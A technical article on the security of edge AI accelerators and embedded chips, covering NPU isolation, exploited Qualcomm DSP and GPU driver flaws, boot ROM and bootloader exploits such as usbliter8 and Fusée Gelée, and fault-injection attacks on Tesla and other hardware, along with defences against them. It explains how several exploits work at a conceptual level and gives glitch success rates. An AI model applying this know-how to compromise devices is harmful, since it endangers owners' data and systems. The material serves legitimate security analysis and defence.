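AMD lets unsigned models run on its accelerator but limits what their code can access, as an operating system does with applications. An accelerator that accepted only signed models would be of little use to independent developers.

The microcontroller's firmware has one privileged context, which handles management commands from the driver, such as creating a job. Each job runs its control instructions in its own unprivileged context. A memory management unit in the microcontroller isolates these contexts from each other. Each context also has its own mailbox, so a job cannot submit a management command through its ordinary work queue.

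The firmware assigns each job one or more columns of the grid and programs isolation registers to separate them from the neighbouring columns.

The DRAM needs a different mechanism because every job uses it. The firmware assigns each group of columns a PASID (process address space identifier), a number that accompanies the group's memory accesses. The IOMMU uses this number to look up which memory belongs to that job's application. If a malicious program tries to copy from an address where another application keeps its camera pictures, the IOMMU looks up the address in the malicious program's own tables. There, the address maps either to that program's memory or to nothing. The program cannot use another application's PASID because the microcontroller sets the number.

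AMD has to enforce these limits while the code runs. The control instructions are in a 64 MB buffer that the application can still write to after it submits the job, so checking them in advance would prove little about what the microcontroller later executes.

Isolation is harder when jobs take turns on the same columns. Some jobs must do so at full load, because AMD's smaller NPUs support six jobs on five columns and its larger ones support 16 jobs on eight. The firmware changes the PASID at each switch, but Santan does not mention whether it also clears the tiles' memory, where the previous job may have left weights or parts of an image. Isolation also depends on the privileged firmware being correct, since a bug there could break it for every job.

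Each compute unit on Qualcomm's card runs one job at a time, and the card does not switch between jobs automatically. Each job has its own DMA channel. The management processor decides which parts of the card's DRAM each compute unit can use, and the host cannot access that DRAM directly. If a job crashes, the card restarts only the affected unit, and the host can then collect a copy of that unit's memory if the feature is enabled. The copy helps developers find bugs but could contain model weights, so a manufacturer that wants to keep its model secret from the host's users has reason to leave the feature off.

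The Hailo-8 datasheet lists a firewall and a trusted execution environment. Hailo uses the second term for a filter that controls traffic inside the chip by rules set at start-up. This is narrower than the usual meaning, an isolated area of a processor. The datasheet does not describe how the chip would separate different users' neural networks.

Arm's Ethos-U, a small NPU for embedded chips, relies more on software, at least under Linux. Its driver copies each application's commands into a separate buffer and checks, among other things, that each data transfer stays within the memory provided for the job. If the chip has no IOMMU between the NPU and the DRAM, nothing else would stop a bad transfer that this check missed.

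### The DSP driver that attackers exploited

Signed firmware and drivers can still contain bugs, and anyone who can run a program on the device may be able to send requests that trigger them. Attackers have done this on phones with Qualcomm chips.

One route was the digital signal processor (DSP), a processor designed for sound and images. Qualcomm's DSPs also run neural networks, and the AIC100's compute units are DSPs of the same Hexagon family. Check Point Research describes how an app uses one. The app calls a library, which passes the request to a driver in the kernel (the core of the operating system). The driver puts a message in a queue for the DSP and waits for the reply. To avoid copying large amounts of data, the driver lets the DSP use some of the app's memory directly and must track every shared region.

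CVE-2024-43047 is the public identifier for a security flaw in how the driver tracks memory shared with the DSP. Jenkins (2024), of Google's Project Zero, explains that the driver counts the uses of each shared region and deletes its record of the region when the count reaches zero. When the DSP finishes a job, it returns a list of identifiers, and the driver looks up which regions to release. Two regions could match the same identifier, so the driver sometimes lowered the wrong count and deleted a record that another job still needed, an error called a use-after-free. An attacker can fill the freed memory with data of their choosing, which the kernel then treats as its own record.

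Conghui Wang of Amnesty International found another way to reach the same bug. An attacker can load unsigned code onto the DSP, and that code could return false identifiers, which the driver accepted. Confining the code on an accelerator is therefore not enough if the kernel accepts the accelerator's output without checking it.

The evidence that attackers used this particular flaw is strong but indirect. Google received logs of six crashes caused by an exploit, with traces pointing to December 2023, but never obtained the exploit itself. In two and a half months, Jenkins and a colleague found six bugs in the driver, three of which could have caused the crashes. Jenkins ruled out one because it affected only newer kernels and discounted another because it should have left different messages in the logs. Google then classed the remaining bug as exploited, although Jenkins acknowledged that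 the match was not beyond doubt. Qualcomm also warned of targeted attacks, according to TechTarget's *High severity Qualcomm zero day vulnerability under attack*. Jenkins judged that the likely technique, combined with a leak of kernel addresses, would let an attacker run code in the kernel or read and write its memory.

In *From Zero To Root*, Gong, a member of Google's Android Red Team, reports seven flaws in the first generation of Qualcomm's driver and four in the second, which dates from May 2025. Gong used one of the four, CVE-2025-47394, to gain root access (full administrative control) on the latest Qualcomm devices, starting from an app with no permissions.

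### A graphics processor that could reach all of memory

The second route was the graphics processor (GPU), which also runs neural networks on many phones. Qualcomm's *June 2025 Security Bulletin* (2025) describes CVE-2025-21479 as memory corruption caused by unauthorised commands inside the GPU. The affected chips include dozens of phone processors and the Snapdragon AR1, a chip for smart glasses.

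A GPU finds data in DRAM through its own translation tables, which should confine each app's work much as AMD's PASIDs do. *From graphics driver to root shell* (Pazukhin, 2026) explains a flaw that let an app make the GPU load new tables that the attacker had written. The GPU would then read or write any physical address the attacker chose.

Pazukhin, of the security company Jamf, analysed the consequences on Samsung phones. These phones have a hypervisor, a program with more privileges than the kernel, which restricts the main processor's memory accesses. This is meant to protect critical data even after an attacker has taken over the kernel. The GPU's accesses reach the DRAM by a different path, so the hypervisor cannot detect them. The GPU has its own SMMU, but on these phones its settings allowed access to kernel memory. The attack at first took about a second for each GPU access, but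 it ended with the attacker's code running in Android's most privileged process.

Pazukhin considers this a fault in the architecture, because fixing one GPU bug still leaves the hypervisor unable to detect the next attack. The proposed remedies are to check GPU commands more strictly or to let the hypervisor monitor memory accesses from other processors, which Pazukhin expects to be much harder. On any edge device with unified memory, a protection that covers only the main processor is incomplete if the accelerator can write to the same DRAM.

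There is firm evidence that attackers have exploited this flaw. Qualcomm's bulletin cites signs from Google's threat analysts of "limited, targeted exploitation". NVD's *CVE-2025-21479* (2025) records that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

Attacks through GPU drivers have continued. Sharma (2026), in *Hackers used Chrome and Snapdragon GPU flaws to hack Android phones*, reports a campaign that combined a browser flaw with one in Qualcomm's GPU driver. Users exposed their saved logins and Wi-Fi passwords to the attackers just by opening an infected page in an outdated version of Chrome. Both flaws already had patches, so the attack worked only on phones without recent updates.

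### NPU drivers repeat the pattern

Dedicated NPUs have newer drivers, and in 2026 developers disclosed a series of flaws in these drivers. Several were in the Ethos-U driver's check of application commands, which is meant to keep the NPU within bounds.

In May, Bilal (2026) submitted a fix for one that involved simple arithmetic. The driver marked a transfer length as "not set" by storing 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. If an application never set the length, the driver could add to this marker and pass the maximum, at which point a 64-bit number starts again from zero:

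(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 1 = 0 (in 64-bit arithmetic)

The check then treated the transfer as zero bytes long and allowed it, and the NPU could move data using leftover physical addresses. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53170 kernel* (2026) lists this flaw.

In a second patch, Bilal showed that a command in the wrong place could also make the driver's checking code write four bytes past the end of its buffer, so an ordinary program could corrupt kernel memory. OSV's *CVE-2026-53173* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates this flaw 7.8 out of 10 for severity. Both mistakes had been in the driver since its first version. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-68316* (2026) describes another flaw, which made the driver underestimate how much memory some commands would use when each number took up 16 bits or more.

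AMD's NPU driver had comparable problems. OSV's *CVE-2026-23424* (2026) reports that the driver did not check whether a command's stated length fitted the remaining space in the buffer. Four months later, OSV's *CVE-2026-72331* (2026) described a possible use-after-free in the same driver. AMD's hardware isolation does not protect against such bugs, because the driver runs in the kernel and handles the application's request before the NPU does.

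The firmware can also contain flaws. In May, Intel (2026) disclosed that a faulty check in its NPU firmware let a local user without special privileges cause a denial of service, in which all or part of the system stops working. Intel employees found the flaw, and the company fixed it in new driver releases for Linux and Windows. Intel had disclosed a similar firmware flaw in February.

No one seems to have reported an attack that used any of these NPU flaws. One likely reason is that attackers already have well-studied routes through GPUs and DSPs, which are present in far more phones. The flaws also require the attacker to run a program on the device first. Any installed app can be that program on a phone, but on a camera that runs one fixed application, the attacker has to break into that application before attacking the driver.

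A manufacturer can reduce the risk by letting only one program use the accelerator, but such restrictions may not block all other access. Jenkins notes that ordinary Android apps cannot open the DSP driver directly, but on some phones they can get limited access to it through a system service.

A restart clears an attacker's changes to the kernel in memory, and secure boot should reject any changes to the signed software in flash. But the restarted device loads the same signed driver with the same bug, so the attacker can repeat the exploit until the manufacturer's fix arrives.

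## Flaws in trusted boot code

A bug in signed boot code gives an attacker control before the device has finished its checks and sometimes before it has locked away its keys, whereas the driver bugs described above give control after start-up.

Secure boot verifies the next program and its metadata, but boot code also reads boot options, configuration files and USB packets, which usually carry no signature. If the code that reads them has a bug, an attacker can use malicious data to take over a validly signed program without breaking any cryptography.

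Whether anyone can fix such a bug depends mainly on how early the faulty code runs. A manufacturer can update a start-up script or a bootloader but not a boot ROM, so a bug in the ROM normally lasts as long as the chip.

### An unsigned configuration file on the Jetson

In *Security Advisory*, Kaiser, a researcher at the security company ONEKEY, describes a late-stage flaw in NVIDIA's Jetson Xavier, Orin and Thor modules, which ONEKEY disclosed in September 2026. The bug was in the initrd, a small temporary file system that Linux loads first so that it can find and unlock the real disk. Unlocking normally works like this:

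1. NVIDIA's installation tool divides the disk into a boot partition, which stays readable, and a root partition, which contains the operating system and the applications.
2. At the first start, the root partition is still unencrypted. A configuration file tells the start-up script in the initrd to encrypt it.
3. The script asks a trusted application, a program inside the trusted execution environment, for a passphrase and encrypts the partition with LUKS, the standard disk encryption for Linux.
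4. At every later start, the script requests the same passphrase and unlocks the partition. The trusted application is then closed to further requests.

The trusted application derives the passphrase from a secret key and the partition's identifier, so even the person who installed the software never learns it.

The configuration file had no signature, and the script executed part of its text as a command. An attacker with physical access could put their own file on the readable partition, then change a boot option in UEFI's set-up menu so that the script looked for its configuration there. The script ran the attacker's text and opened a shell (a command prompt) with root access. The trusted application was still open, so the attacker could also get the key to the disk. Kaiser confirmed that the attack worked on a device whose disk was already encrypted.

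Secure boot did not prevent the attack because the script was NVIDIA's own trusted code. The encryption was sound, but the trusted application could not distinguish the script's request from one an attacker typed into the shell.

NVIDIA had published two related flaws in March 2026. In CVE-2026-24154, according to NVD, an attacker with physical access could inject command-line arguments into the initrd. This could let the attacker run commands. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24153* (2026), an entry in a Croatian vulnerability database, records that the initrd did not disable the trusted application that supplies the disk key. Kaiser says both flaws inspired ONEKEY's work and considers the new flaw a bypass of CVE-2026-24153, at least on version 36.4.3 of the Jetson software, because the attacker's shell can still communicate with the trusted application.

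NVIDIA appears to have repaired the reported input without checking the other inputs. NVD lists 35.6.4 and 36.5 as the first releases in their branches without CVE-2026-24154, but ONEKEY lists both as having the new flaw.

NVIDIA's second repair removed every place where the script executed text in this way and added a format check for each field. When ONEKEY published, three branches of the Jetson software had the fix, but the 38 branch, which supports only the Thor modules T5000 and T4000, did not.

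For devices that could not yet be updated, Kaiser recommended putting a password on the set-up menu and setting its waiting time to zero, so that an attacker could not reach the boot option. A more capable attacker could skip the menu and rewrite the flash chip, which stores the menu's settings in the encrypted key blob. The blob's key comes from the OemK1 fuse, so an attacker could replace the blob if the manufacturer left OemK1 at its default value. Kaiser also advised burning a secret OemK1 and, ideally, the SecurityMode fuse.

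The update may not end the problem, because the old script still has a valid signature. An attacker with access to the disk could put it back unless the device has rollback protection for this stage. As Kaiser describes it, the passphrase depends on the key and the partition but not on the version of the script. Apple (2026) describes a different design, in which its chips since the A10 can derive keys from both a secret unique to the device and a hash of the security processor's operating system. Changing that operating system changes the key, so an attacker who replaces it without the user's authorisation should not be able to recover the old data.

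### Bootloaders that manufacturers can still replace

Bugs one stage earlier, in the bootloader, give an attacker control before Linux starts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Quietly Patches Tegra 'Selfblow' Exploit* describes a 2019 case in NVIDIA's Tegra chips, the family used in Jetson modules. One bootloader loaded the next without checking the destination address in memory. An attacker who controlled that address could write anywhere in memory, and the researcher who found the flaw reported that it completely defeated secure boot. The faulty bootloader was in flash, so NVIDIA could fix it with an ordinary update.

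*Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* (Katze, 2025) describes two more bootloader flaws in the Magic Leap One, a headset built on NVIDIA's Tegra X2. Magic Leap was shutting down the servers needed to activate the headset, and Katze objected to turning working devices into waste. The first flaw, in code that unpacks disk images, gave Katze control of the headset through its USB connection. The second, in code that loads the device tree, a file that describes the hardware to Linux, let Katze's changes survive a restart.

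Katze found the first flaw by reading source code that NVIDIA makes available, then exploited Magic Leap's modified version without seeing its source. A bug in a chip maker's sample bootloader can therefore end up in the products of every company that builds on it, and each company has to issue its own fix. Owners of a device that its maker no longer supports may never get one.

### usbliter8 and Apple's boot ROM

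On 18 June 2026, the research firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an exploit for the boot ROM in Apple's A12 and A13 chips and the related S4 and S5. These chips date from 2018 and 2019. 9to5Mac's *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips* lists the products with these chips, including the iPhone XS, XR and 11, several iPads, the Apple Watch Series 4 and 5, the HomePod mini and the Studio Display.

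The attack uses Device Firmware Update (DFU) mode, in which an iPhone with damaged software can receive a new copy over USB. The attack depends on a hardware fault and a fault in the boot ROM's settings.

Paganini (2026), in *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices*, explains the hardware fault. The USB controller, a Synopsys design, writes each incoming setup packet directly into memory. It stores three, and when a fourth arrives it moves its write position back by 24 bytes, the length of three full packets. But the controller also accepts shorter packets, and after those it moves forward only by the number of bytes written. Three packets of four bytes produce a net movement of:

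3 × 4 − 24 = −12 bytes

Each round leaves the write position 12 bytes too low, so the controller eventually overwrites memory that has nothing to do with USB.

An IOMMU should confine the USB controller's writes to its own buffer. On the A12 and A13, however, the boot ROM leaves Apple's IOMMU, called the DART, in a bypass mode that lets the controller write anywhere in the chip's internal working memory. The A14's boot ROM configures the DART correctly, which Paradigm Shift says makes the fault unexploitable there. The older A11 is not vulnerable because its USB driver resets the write position after every packet.

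An attacker who can overwrite memory this way can change the addresses that determine which code the boot ROM runs next. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* that the A13 took more work to exploit than the A12 because it uses Pointer Authentication, which protects return addresses against tampering. Paradigm Shift got around this protection by corrupting other data in several stages. On both chips, the attacker can then start an unsigned bootloader or temporarily enable debugging.

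No update can remove the flaw, because one fault is in the controller's circuits, the other is in the boot ROM's settings, and the attack happens before the chip loads any software that Apple could change. But the exploit alters only working memory, so the attacker has to connect to the device again after every normal restart.

The attack requires possession of the device and a programmable board such as a Raspberry Pi Pico 2, because an ordinary USB controller cannot send such malformed packets. Elcomsoft, which sells tools for extracting data from phones, was already building the exploit into its own product when it published *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026), within a month of the exploit. The company had also extended the A12 version so that an exploited device would accept unsigned images through existing restore software. The last comparable exploit, checkm8, appeared in 2019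 and affects Apple's chips from the A5 to the A11.

### What the Secure Enclave still protects

Apple told SecurityWeek that usbliter8, an exploit that takes control of the main processor's boot ROM, does not bypass Apple's data protection or give direct access to files, photos or messages (*New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*).

The keys to that data are in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on the same chip. It has its own boot ROM, which checks its operating system independently. It uses part of the device's ordinary DRAM but encrypts and authenticates everything it stores there, so the main processor can read only encrypted data. Its keys ultimately depend on a secret in the fuses that even the Secure Enclave's software cannot read.

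Unlocking the owner's files also requires the passcode. In products first released since autumn 2020, a separate storage chip counts wrong guesses and, after ten on an iPhone, erases the data needed for decryption. The iPhones that usbliter8 affects are all older, and their earlier version of the chip lacks this counter, so the Secure Enclave has to enforce the limit itself.

Apple also restricts what data is accessible in DFU mode. Since the A12, the boot ROM has set a register before entering DFU mode, and the Secure Enclave uses that register to withhold the keys for passcode-protected data. The register should already be set when an attacker's first packet arrives, because the device has entered DFU mode by then.

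Paradigm Shift warns that control of the boot ROM opens more ways to attack the Secure Enclave, though it has not demonstrated such an attack. The A13, unlike the A12, has an additional defence called the Boot Monitor, a circuit that separately hashes the Secure Enclave's operating system. Apple designed it to keep data keys bound to the correct software even if the Secure Enclave's own boot ROM has a flaw.

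These barriers protect an owner's data from a thief, but they do much less to protect a private neural network in a company's app from a phone owner who knows the passcode. The owner could start a modified operating system, unlock the files with the passcode and probably copy the network's weights. Face recognition is better protected on the affected chips, because the neural engine that processes face data is inside the Secure Enclave.

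### Recovery mode on the Tegra X2

After taking over the headset's bootloader, Katze used fault injection to read the boot ROM from a Tegra X2 development kit. The ROM's code for USB recovery mode contained a flaw. It was difficult to exploit because Katze could reach memory only from the USB controller's side, but the attack eventually ran code at the chip's highest privilege level.

Katze presented the result in December 2025 at 39C3, the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. The flaw affects every Tegra X2, and the exploit also works on the computers in Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5. According to Red Hot Cyber, an attacker needs access to a USB interface, and NVIDIA cannot fix the flaw with a software update. Plausible users of the exploit are car owners, and researchers with computers from scrapped cars, who want to study or change the software.

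Recovery mode had also failed on earlier Tegra chips. *Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018) describes Fusée Gelée, a flaw that affected devices including the Nintendo Switch. Recovery mode accepted only signed commands, but the boot ROM copied each command and its attached program into memory before checking the signature. A separate mistake let a connected computer request a two-byte status report and specify a length of up to 65,535 bytes. The ROM copied that many bytes into a much smaller buffer, which could overwrite return addresses with the attacker's data and make the processor run the unsigned program.

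Temkin believed the flaw was absent from the X2 and later chips. Katze's work shows that its absence did not make the X2's recovery mode safe.

Qualcomm's boot ROMs have a comparable mode called Emergency Download. In their Black Hat Asia slides, Kozlov and Anufrienko (2026) describe a flaw in this mode on the MDM9207, a modem chip. The ROM combined two conditions incorrectly, so transfers above a certain size bypassed the check on their destination address. This let the researchers write to memory of their choice and run their own code in the boot ROM.

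These flaws recur in recovery modes because recovery modes have to work when everything else on the device has failed. They cannot rely on later, updatable software, yet they must communicate with an unknown computer over USB, a complicated protocol. A manufacturer that removes recovery mode avoids this risk but may have to discard any device with a corrupt bootloader.

### Defences and their limits

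Signing the configuration would have stopped the attack on the Jetson's start-up script, but a manufacturer cannot sign settings in advance if users can change them later. Apple solves this on Macs with its own chips by having the Secure Enclave sign a file of security settings with a key that exists only on that Mac. The file includes a value that must match one in separate secure storage, so an attacker cannot restore an older file with weaker settings.

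Boot code still has to read some unsigned data, such as the USB packets that start a recovery session. Keeping the code that parses this data small leaves fewer places for bugs. In Fusée Gelée, the flaw was in the code that handled a routine status request that was unrelated to checking or loading software.

Compilers can catch some of the remaining mistakes. Since iOS 14, Apple has built iBoot, its updatable bootloader, with added checks that stop most buffer overflows. Such checks could have caught Fusée Gelée's oversized copy, but not usbliter8's bad writes, because those came from the USB controller's circuits, not compiled code.

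Memory protection can limit the damage from both kinds of error. On the chips that Temkin studied, the boot ROM let the processor execute data anywhere in its working memory, so attackers could run their own program as soon as they changed the return address. The A14 is the best evidence that protection helps, since correct DART settings alone blocked usbliter8. These settings must be in place before the first USB packet arrives, and the ROM's designers have to get them right before manufacture.

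The Fusée Gelée exploit took control before the boot ROM had locked access to the fuses, so an attacker could read the keys stored there. Before accepting any data over USB, a chip can lock every secret that recovery mode does not need, which reduces the damage from such an exploit.

The Jetson's disk key is harder to lock early because the start-up script needs it to unlock the disk. But the script could finish checking all its unsigned inputs before requesting the passphrase, and the trusted application could refuse a second request until the next restart. Neither measure would be enough alone, because an attacker who took over the script before its first request could still make that request. NVIDIA therefore also had to fix the script.

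Some boot ROMs allow small repairs through fuses. Temkin describes "ipatches" on Tegra chips, which change selected parts of the ROM's behaviour. A manufacturer can add them in the factory, but burning the production fuse blocks access to them. This prevents an attacker from adding malicious patches, but also prevents the manufacturer from repairing a device already on sale. Temkin suggested a new ipatch for future devices and had no solution for existing ones.

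When a flaw can't be patched, the remaining options are to replace the device or control physical access to it. Paradigm Shift considers newer hardware the most effective remedy for usbliter8. Paganini advises organisations to list their affected devices, replace those in sensitive roles first and restrict untrusted USB connections. The computer in a car or an industrial robot is harder to replace than a phone, so the manufacturer may have to settle for putting the USB connection behind a locked or sealed casing, which delays a thief but does not stop an owner with time to open it.

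## Forcing a chip to skip its checks

A bug-free boot ROM can still run forged software if an attacker uses fault injection during the check. The fault causes the processor to make a mistake, such as skipping an instruction, and then continue running.

### From a voltage drop to an accepted signature

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. During each step, signals travel through a chain of logic gates, and at the next tick small storage cells called flip-flops capture the result. The result is correct only if:

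delay through the gates + set-up time ≤ clock period

Set-up time is how long a signal must stay stable before the clock ticks. The clock on a 1.6 GHz chip, like the one in Tesla's HW3 Autopilot computer, ticks every 0.625 nanoseconds.

A lower supply voltage weakens the transistors, so the gates take longer to switch. If the drop is deep enough, the flip-flop captures a wrong or unstable value, as Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) explain in *GlitchLab*. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compare an unstable cell to a ball at the top of a hill that may roll into either valley. The voltage then recovers, and the processor continues with whatever value the flip-flop holds.

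If the corrupted value was data, a number is wrong. If it was part of an instruction, the processor may execute a different instruction or effectively skip it. Signature checks are vulnerable because they usually end in one decision. The compiled program often tells the processor to jump to an error routine if the signature is invalid, and the next instruction starts the software. A processor that skips the jump starts the forged software, even though the signature scheme is intact and the attacker has no key. Christian Werling, who attacked Tesla's entertainment computer this way, described the processor's behaviour in Just Auto's *German students hack into a Tesla Model 3*: "It has a hiccup, skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code."

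The attacker has to find the right moment, strength and duration for the disturbance, which does nothing if it is too weak and crashes the chip if it is too strong. The useful settings lie in a small, irregular region between these extremes. That region varies with the device and its firmware, so finding it can be most of the work of an attack.

Software can now do much of this searching. Hossain and colleagues at the test-equipment maker Keysight built a program that learns from every response, including crashes. On three test boards, it needed 2 to 85 times fewer attempts than established search methods to corrupt an encryption or break a program loop. It also got past a password check that the established methods failed to break within 5,000 attempts.

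### Voltage, clock, electromagnetic pulse and laser

Liu and colleagues collected prices and success rates for the main methods. The last two columns draw on their descriptions.

| Method | Equipment cost | Reported success per attempt | Area affected | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock | $50 to $600 | 1.4% | Everything on the same supply or clock | Connect to the circuit board, often after removing parts |
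| Electromagnetic pulse | $4,000 to over $10,000 | About 2% | A small region under a coil | Place the coil close to the chip |
| Laser | $500 to over $50,000 | About 100% | Down to a single bit | Open the chip's package |

The success rates come from separate experiments on different chips, so they show little beyond the order of the methods.

A clock fault violates the same inequality by making a tick arrive early instead of slowing the gates. In experiments, clock and voltage faults produced identical errors. An electromagnetic pulse induces a brief voltage change in one part of the chip and may also disturb the flip-flops directly. A laser creates a current in the cells it hits, which can flip a chosen bit.

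Electromagnetic pulses suit attacks on phones because the attacker doesn't have to alter the circuit board. Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes such an attack on the MediaTek Dimensity 7300, a chip in many Android phones. Its boot ROM has a recovery mode with commands for reading and writing memory, restricted to a short list of addresses. A pulse during a read command made the ROM return its entire contents. A pulse during a write command then bypassed the address check and let the researchers run their own code at the processor's highest privilege level. The project took about three months. TSMC makes this chip on a 4-nanometre process, so very small transistors do not prevent the attack.

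### The hidden bootloader in the Tegra X2

Several researchers had used voltage faults against NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner and colleagues (2021) tested whether its successor, the X2, had the same weakness. The X2 ran Tesla's Autopilot and entertainment systems in Mercedes-Benz cars.

The researchers first read the part of the boot ROM that ordinary software can access and found an undocumented bootloader that NVIDIA keeps for testing. It accepts a program over a serial connection, verifies a simple checksum and runs the program with the highest privileges, without requiring a signature. Fuses disable this bootloader in shipped products, but the boot ROM still has to read the fuses and act on them. A fault at that moment could make it start the bootloader anyway.

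The researchers first had to find the right moment to inject the fault. Searching the whole period from reset to the first code they controlled would have taken 8.5 days per pass. They found an electrical signal that appears only after the fuse check, which cut each pass to about eight minutes. The first two successes came after roughly eight hours. Once they knew the timing, they could open the hidden bootloader within ten seconds, and usually within two.

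Bittner and colleagues used it to extract the complete boot ROM and the keys held in fuses and registers, then used the keys to decrypt MB1, NVIDIA's first bootloader. With the fuse values, an attacker could also decrypt the later boot software of a company that built a product on the chip. The researchers warned that a small implant could repeat the fault at every start, because it takes only seconds. A group called Team Xecuter had already made such an implant for the Switch.

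NVIDIA repeated the experiment and confirmed that the attack affects the X2 and earlier chips. It also told Bittner and colleagues that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures, which would include the Orin and Thor, but the researchers did not test any of them. The X2 had none of the software defences that experts recommend, although NVIDIA certainly knew of most of them, since they appeared in leaked boot code for a revised X1.

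A fault attack can also reveal a flaw that is easier to exploit. Katze found the X2's USB flaw by using a fault attack to read the chip's boot ROM.

### Tesla's HW3 and HW4 computers

In 2019, Tesla replaced NVIDIA's chip with its own in an Autopilot computer called HW3. Researchers from TU Berlin presented a voltage attack on HW3 at the Chaos Computer Club (CCC) congress in December 2023. According to the talk's summary on the CCC website, they obtained full administrative control, code, user data and the computer's unique key, which identifies it to Tesla's servers.

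Tesla's chip has a separate security processor that checks the signatures. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) explains that this processor has its own power supply line, so the researchers could disturb it with simple electronics. They used the resulting fault to replace Tesla's hardened Linux with a recovery version that allows remote login. But they spent several months shaping the pulse and altering the circuit board, and they could not read some of the stored data because it was encrypted. Keysight, which sells modern equipment for such attacks, was surprised that the chip had no protection against faults and argued that any professional laboratory with that equipment could repeat the attack.

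HW4 followed in 2023, with two new chips that each contain a three-core NPU. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues describe a chain of certificates much like Qualcomm's. The security processor's boot ROM hashes the root certificate in flash and compares the result with a hash stored in the chip. Two more certificates link the root key to the key that signs the first bootloader.

The researchers replaced the root certificate with their own and built a matching chain below it, so all the later signatures matched their keys. Only the comparison with the stored hash should have failed, so a single fault there was enough to take over the whole chain.

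Kühnapfel and colleagues report that the attack on HW4 was mostly the same as on HW3 and that they met "no new mitigations". They had to remove more components from the board, and Tesla had changed the flash layout, but neither difference is a defence against faults. Tesla had probably finished designing the chip before the HW3 attack became public, so HW4 does not show how the company responded to it.

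### What a half-per-cent success rate means

On one HW4 chip, the team made 60,083 attempts at a rate of 33.38 per second, which takes half an hour. Of these, 292 succeeded. The chance of success per attempt, *p*, and the mean time to a success are therefore:

*p* = 292 / 60,083 ≈ 0.49%

mean time = 1 / (0.0049 × 33.38) ≈ 6 seconds

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It reaches 99% after about 946 attempts, or 28 seconds.

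Those seconds cover only the last stage of the attack. The team first had to obtain an Autopilot computer, identify the security processor's supply, remove components without damaging the board, attach the electronics, write replacement software and find settings that worked. The rate also comes from a single chip, and another may need different settings. But others can reuse much of the team's research. Someone who follows a published method still needs a computer on a bench and some soldering skill, but not months of experiments.

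### Repeated checks, safe values and random delays

Programmers can write code so that a single fault is not enough to bypass a check. NCC Group recommends repeating critical decisions, storing important values alongside their complements (the same bits inverted), adding random delays and treating unexpected results as failures. It also warns that a compiler can undermine these measures. An optimising compiler may remove a second identical check as redundant.

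If an attack needs two independent faults with chances of success *p*₁ and *p*₂, its overall chance is *p*₁ × *p*₂. The boot ROM in Microsoft's Xbox One combined hardened code, random pauses and several layers of protection. These defences protected the console for about 12 years after its launch in 2013, which was most of its commercial life. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) reports that Markus Gaasedelen then broke the boot ROM with two voltage faults in succession. The first skipped the code that sets up memory protection, and the second diverted the processor while it was copying data from flash. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* gives each fault about a 1% chance of success, so both together work about once in 10,000 attempts. Finding the right settings took millions of trial runs.

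Requiring an attacker to cause an additional fault adds little protection if that fault is easy to cause. TROPIC01 is a secure element whose maker, Tropic Square, publishes most of its design. *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element*, by Ledger Donjon, the security team of a hardware wallet maker, describes how one laser pulse made the chip accept an invalid signature. Running altered firmware took one pulse during installation and another at startup, and the two together took about an hour on average. Tropic Square then proposed switching off the maintenance mode in which the chip accepts updates. The researchers found that a third fault forced the chip back into that mode, with a success rate close to 90%. The extra fault therefore barely lowered the attack's overall success rate, and the full attack still took less than an hour.

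TROPIC01 also shows that a safe encoding may not protect against a skipped instruction. Programmers often represent "valid" by a long, unusual number instead of a 1, so that a few flipped bits cannot turn failure into success. The chip's signature routine did this, but the instructions that write the number came directly after those that handle a failure. If the processor skipped one jump, it would continue into them and write the exact number for "valid" after a failed check. Ledger Donjon does not know whether its pulse worked this way. Another routine on the chip compares signatures twice, but the one in the boot ROM compares them only once.

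An attacker can exploit a value meant to detect faults. The RP2350, a microcontroller from Raspberry Pi, reads a known number before its security settings, because a power fault that corrupts the settings should corrupt the number too. But the memory can repeat the last value it read if its power drops. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* explains that Aedan Cullen cut the power just after the chip read the known number, so the chip read that number again as its settings, which switched debugging back on. A number that locks the chip when misread as settings would have been safer.

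Random delays make it harder for an attacker to time a fault. If a delay makes the vulnerable instruction equally likely to run at any of a hundred moments, an attacker who injects faults at a fixed time needs about a hundred times as many attempts, unless a side channel reveals when the delay ends. The security company Hextree found that it could measure the RP2350's random delays this way.

### Voltage and clock detectors

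The RP2350 is a small general-purpose chip rather than an AI accelerator, but researchers have measured its fault detectors in unusual detail. Raspberry Pi offered $10,000, later $20,000, to anyone who could extract a secret from the chip, and paid the full prize to four entrants.

Each of the chip's four detectors contains a pair of storage cells that should always agree. If a disturbance changes only one, the chip resets. One cell also gets its input through a delay, so if a fault flips both at once, the detector should catch it at the next clock tick.

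IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* (2025) reports how often voltage faults altered a test program without triggering any detector:

| Detector sensitivity | Undetected success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Lowest, detectors in effect off | Almost 14% |
| Second-highest | Almost 7% |
| Highest | About 0.00016% |

The highest setting cut the success rate by a factor of nearly 90,000, to one in 625,000 attempts. At 30 attempts a second, IOActive still needed less than six hours on average to succeed. The researchers had ideal conditions because they controlled the chip completely, knew exactly when to act and ran the vulnerable instruction over and over. IOActive estimates that an attack on a real product with software defences could take several months with this method.

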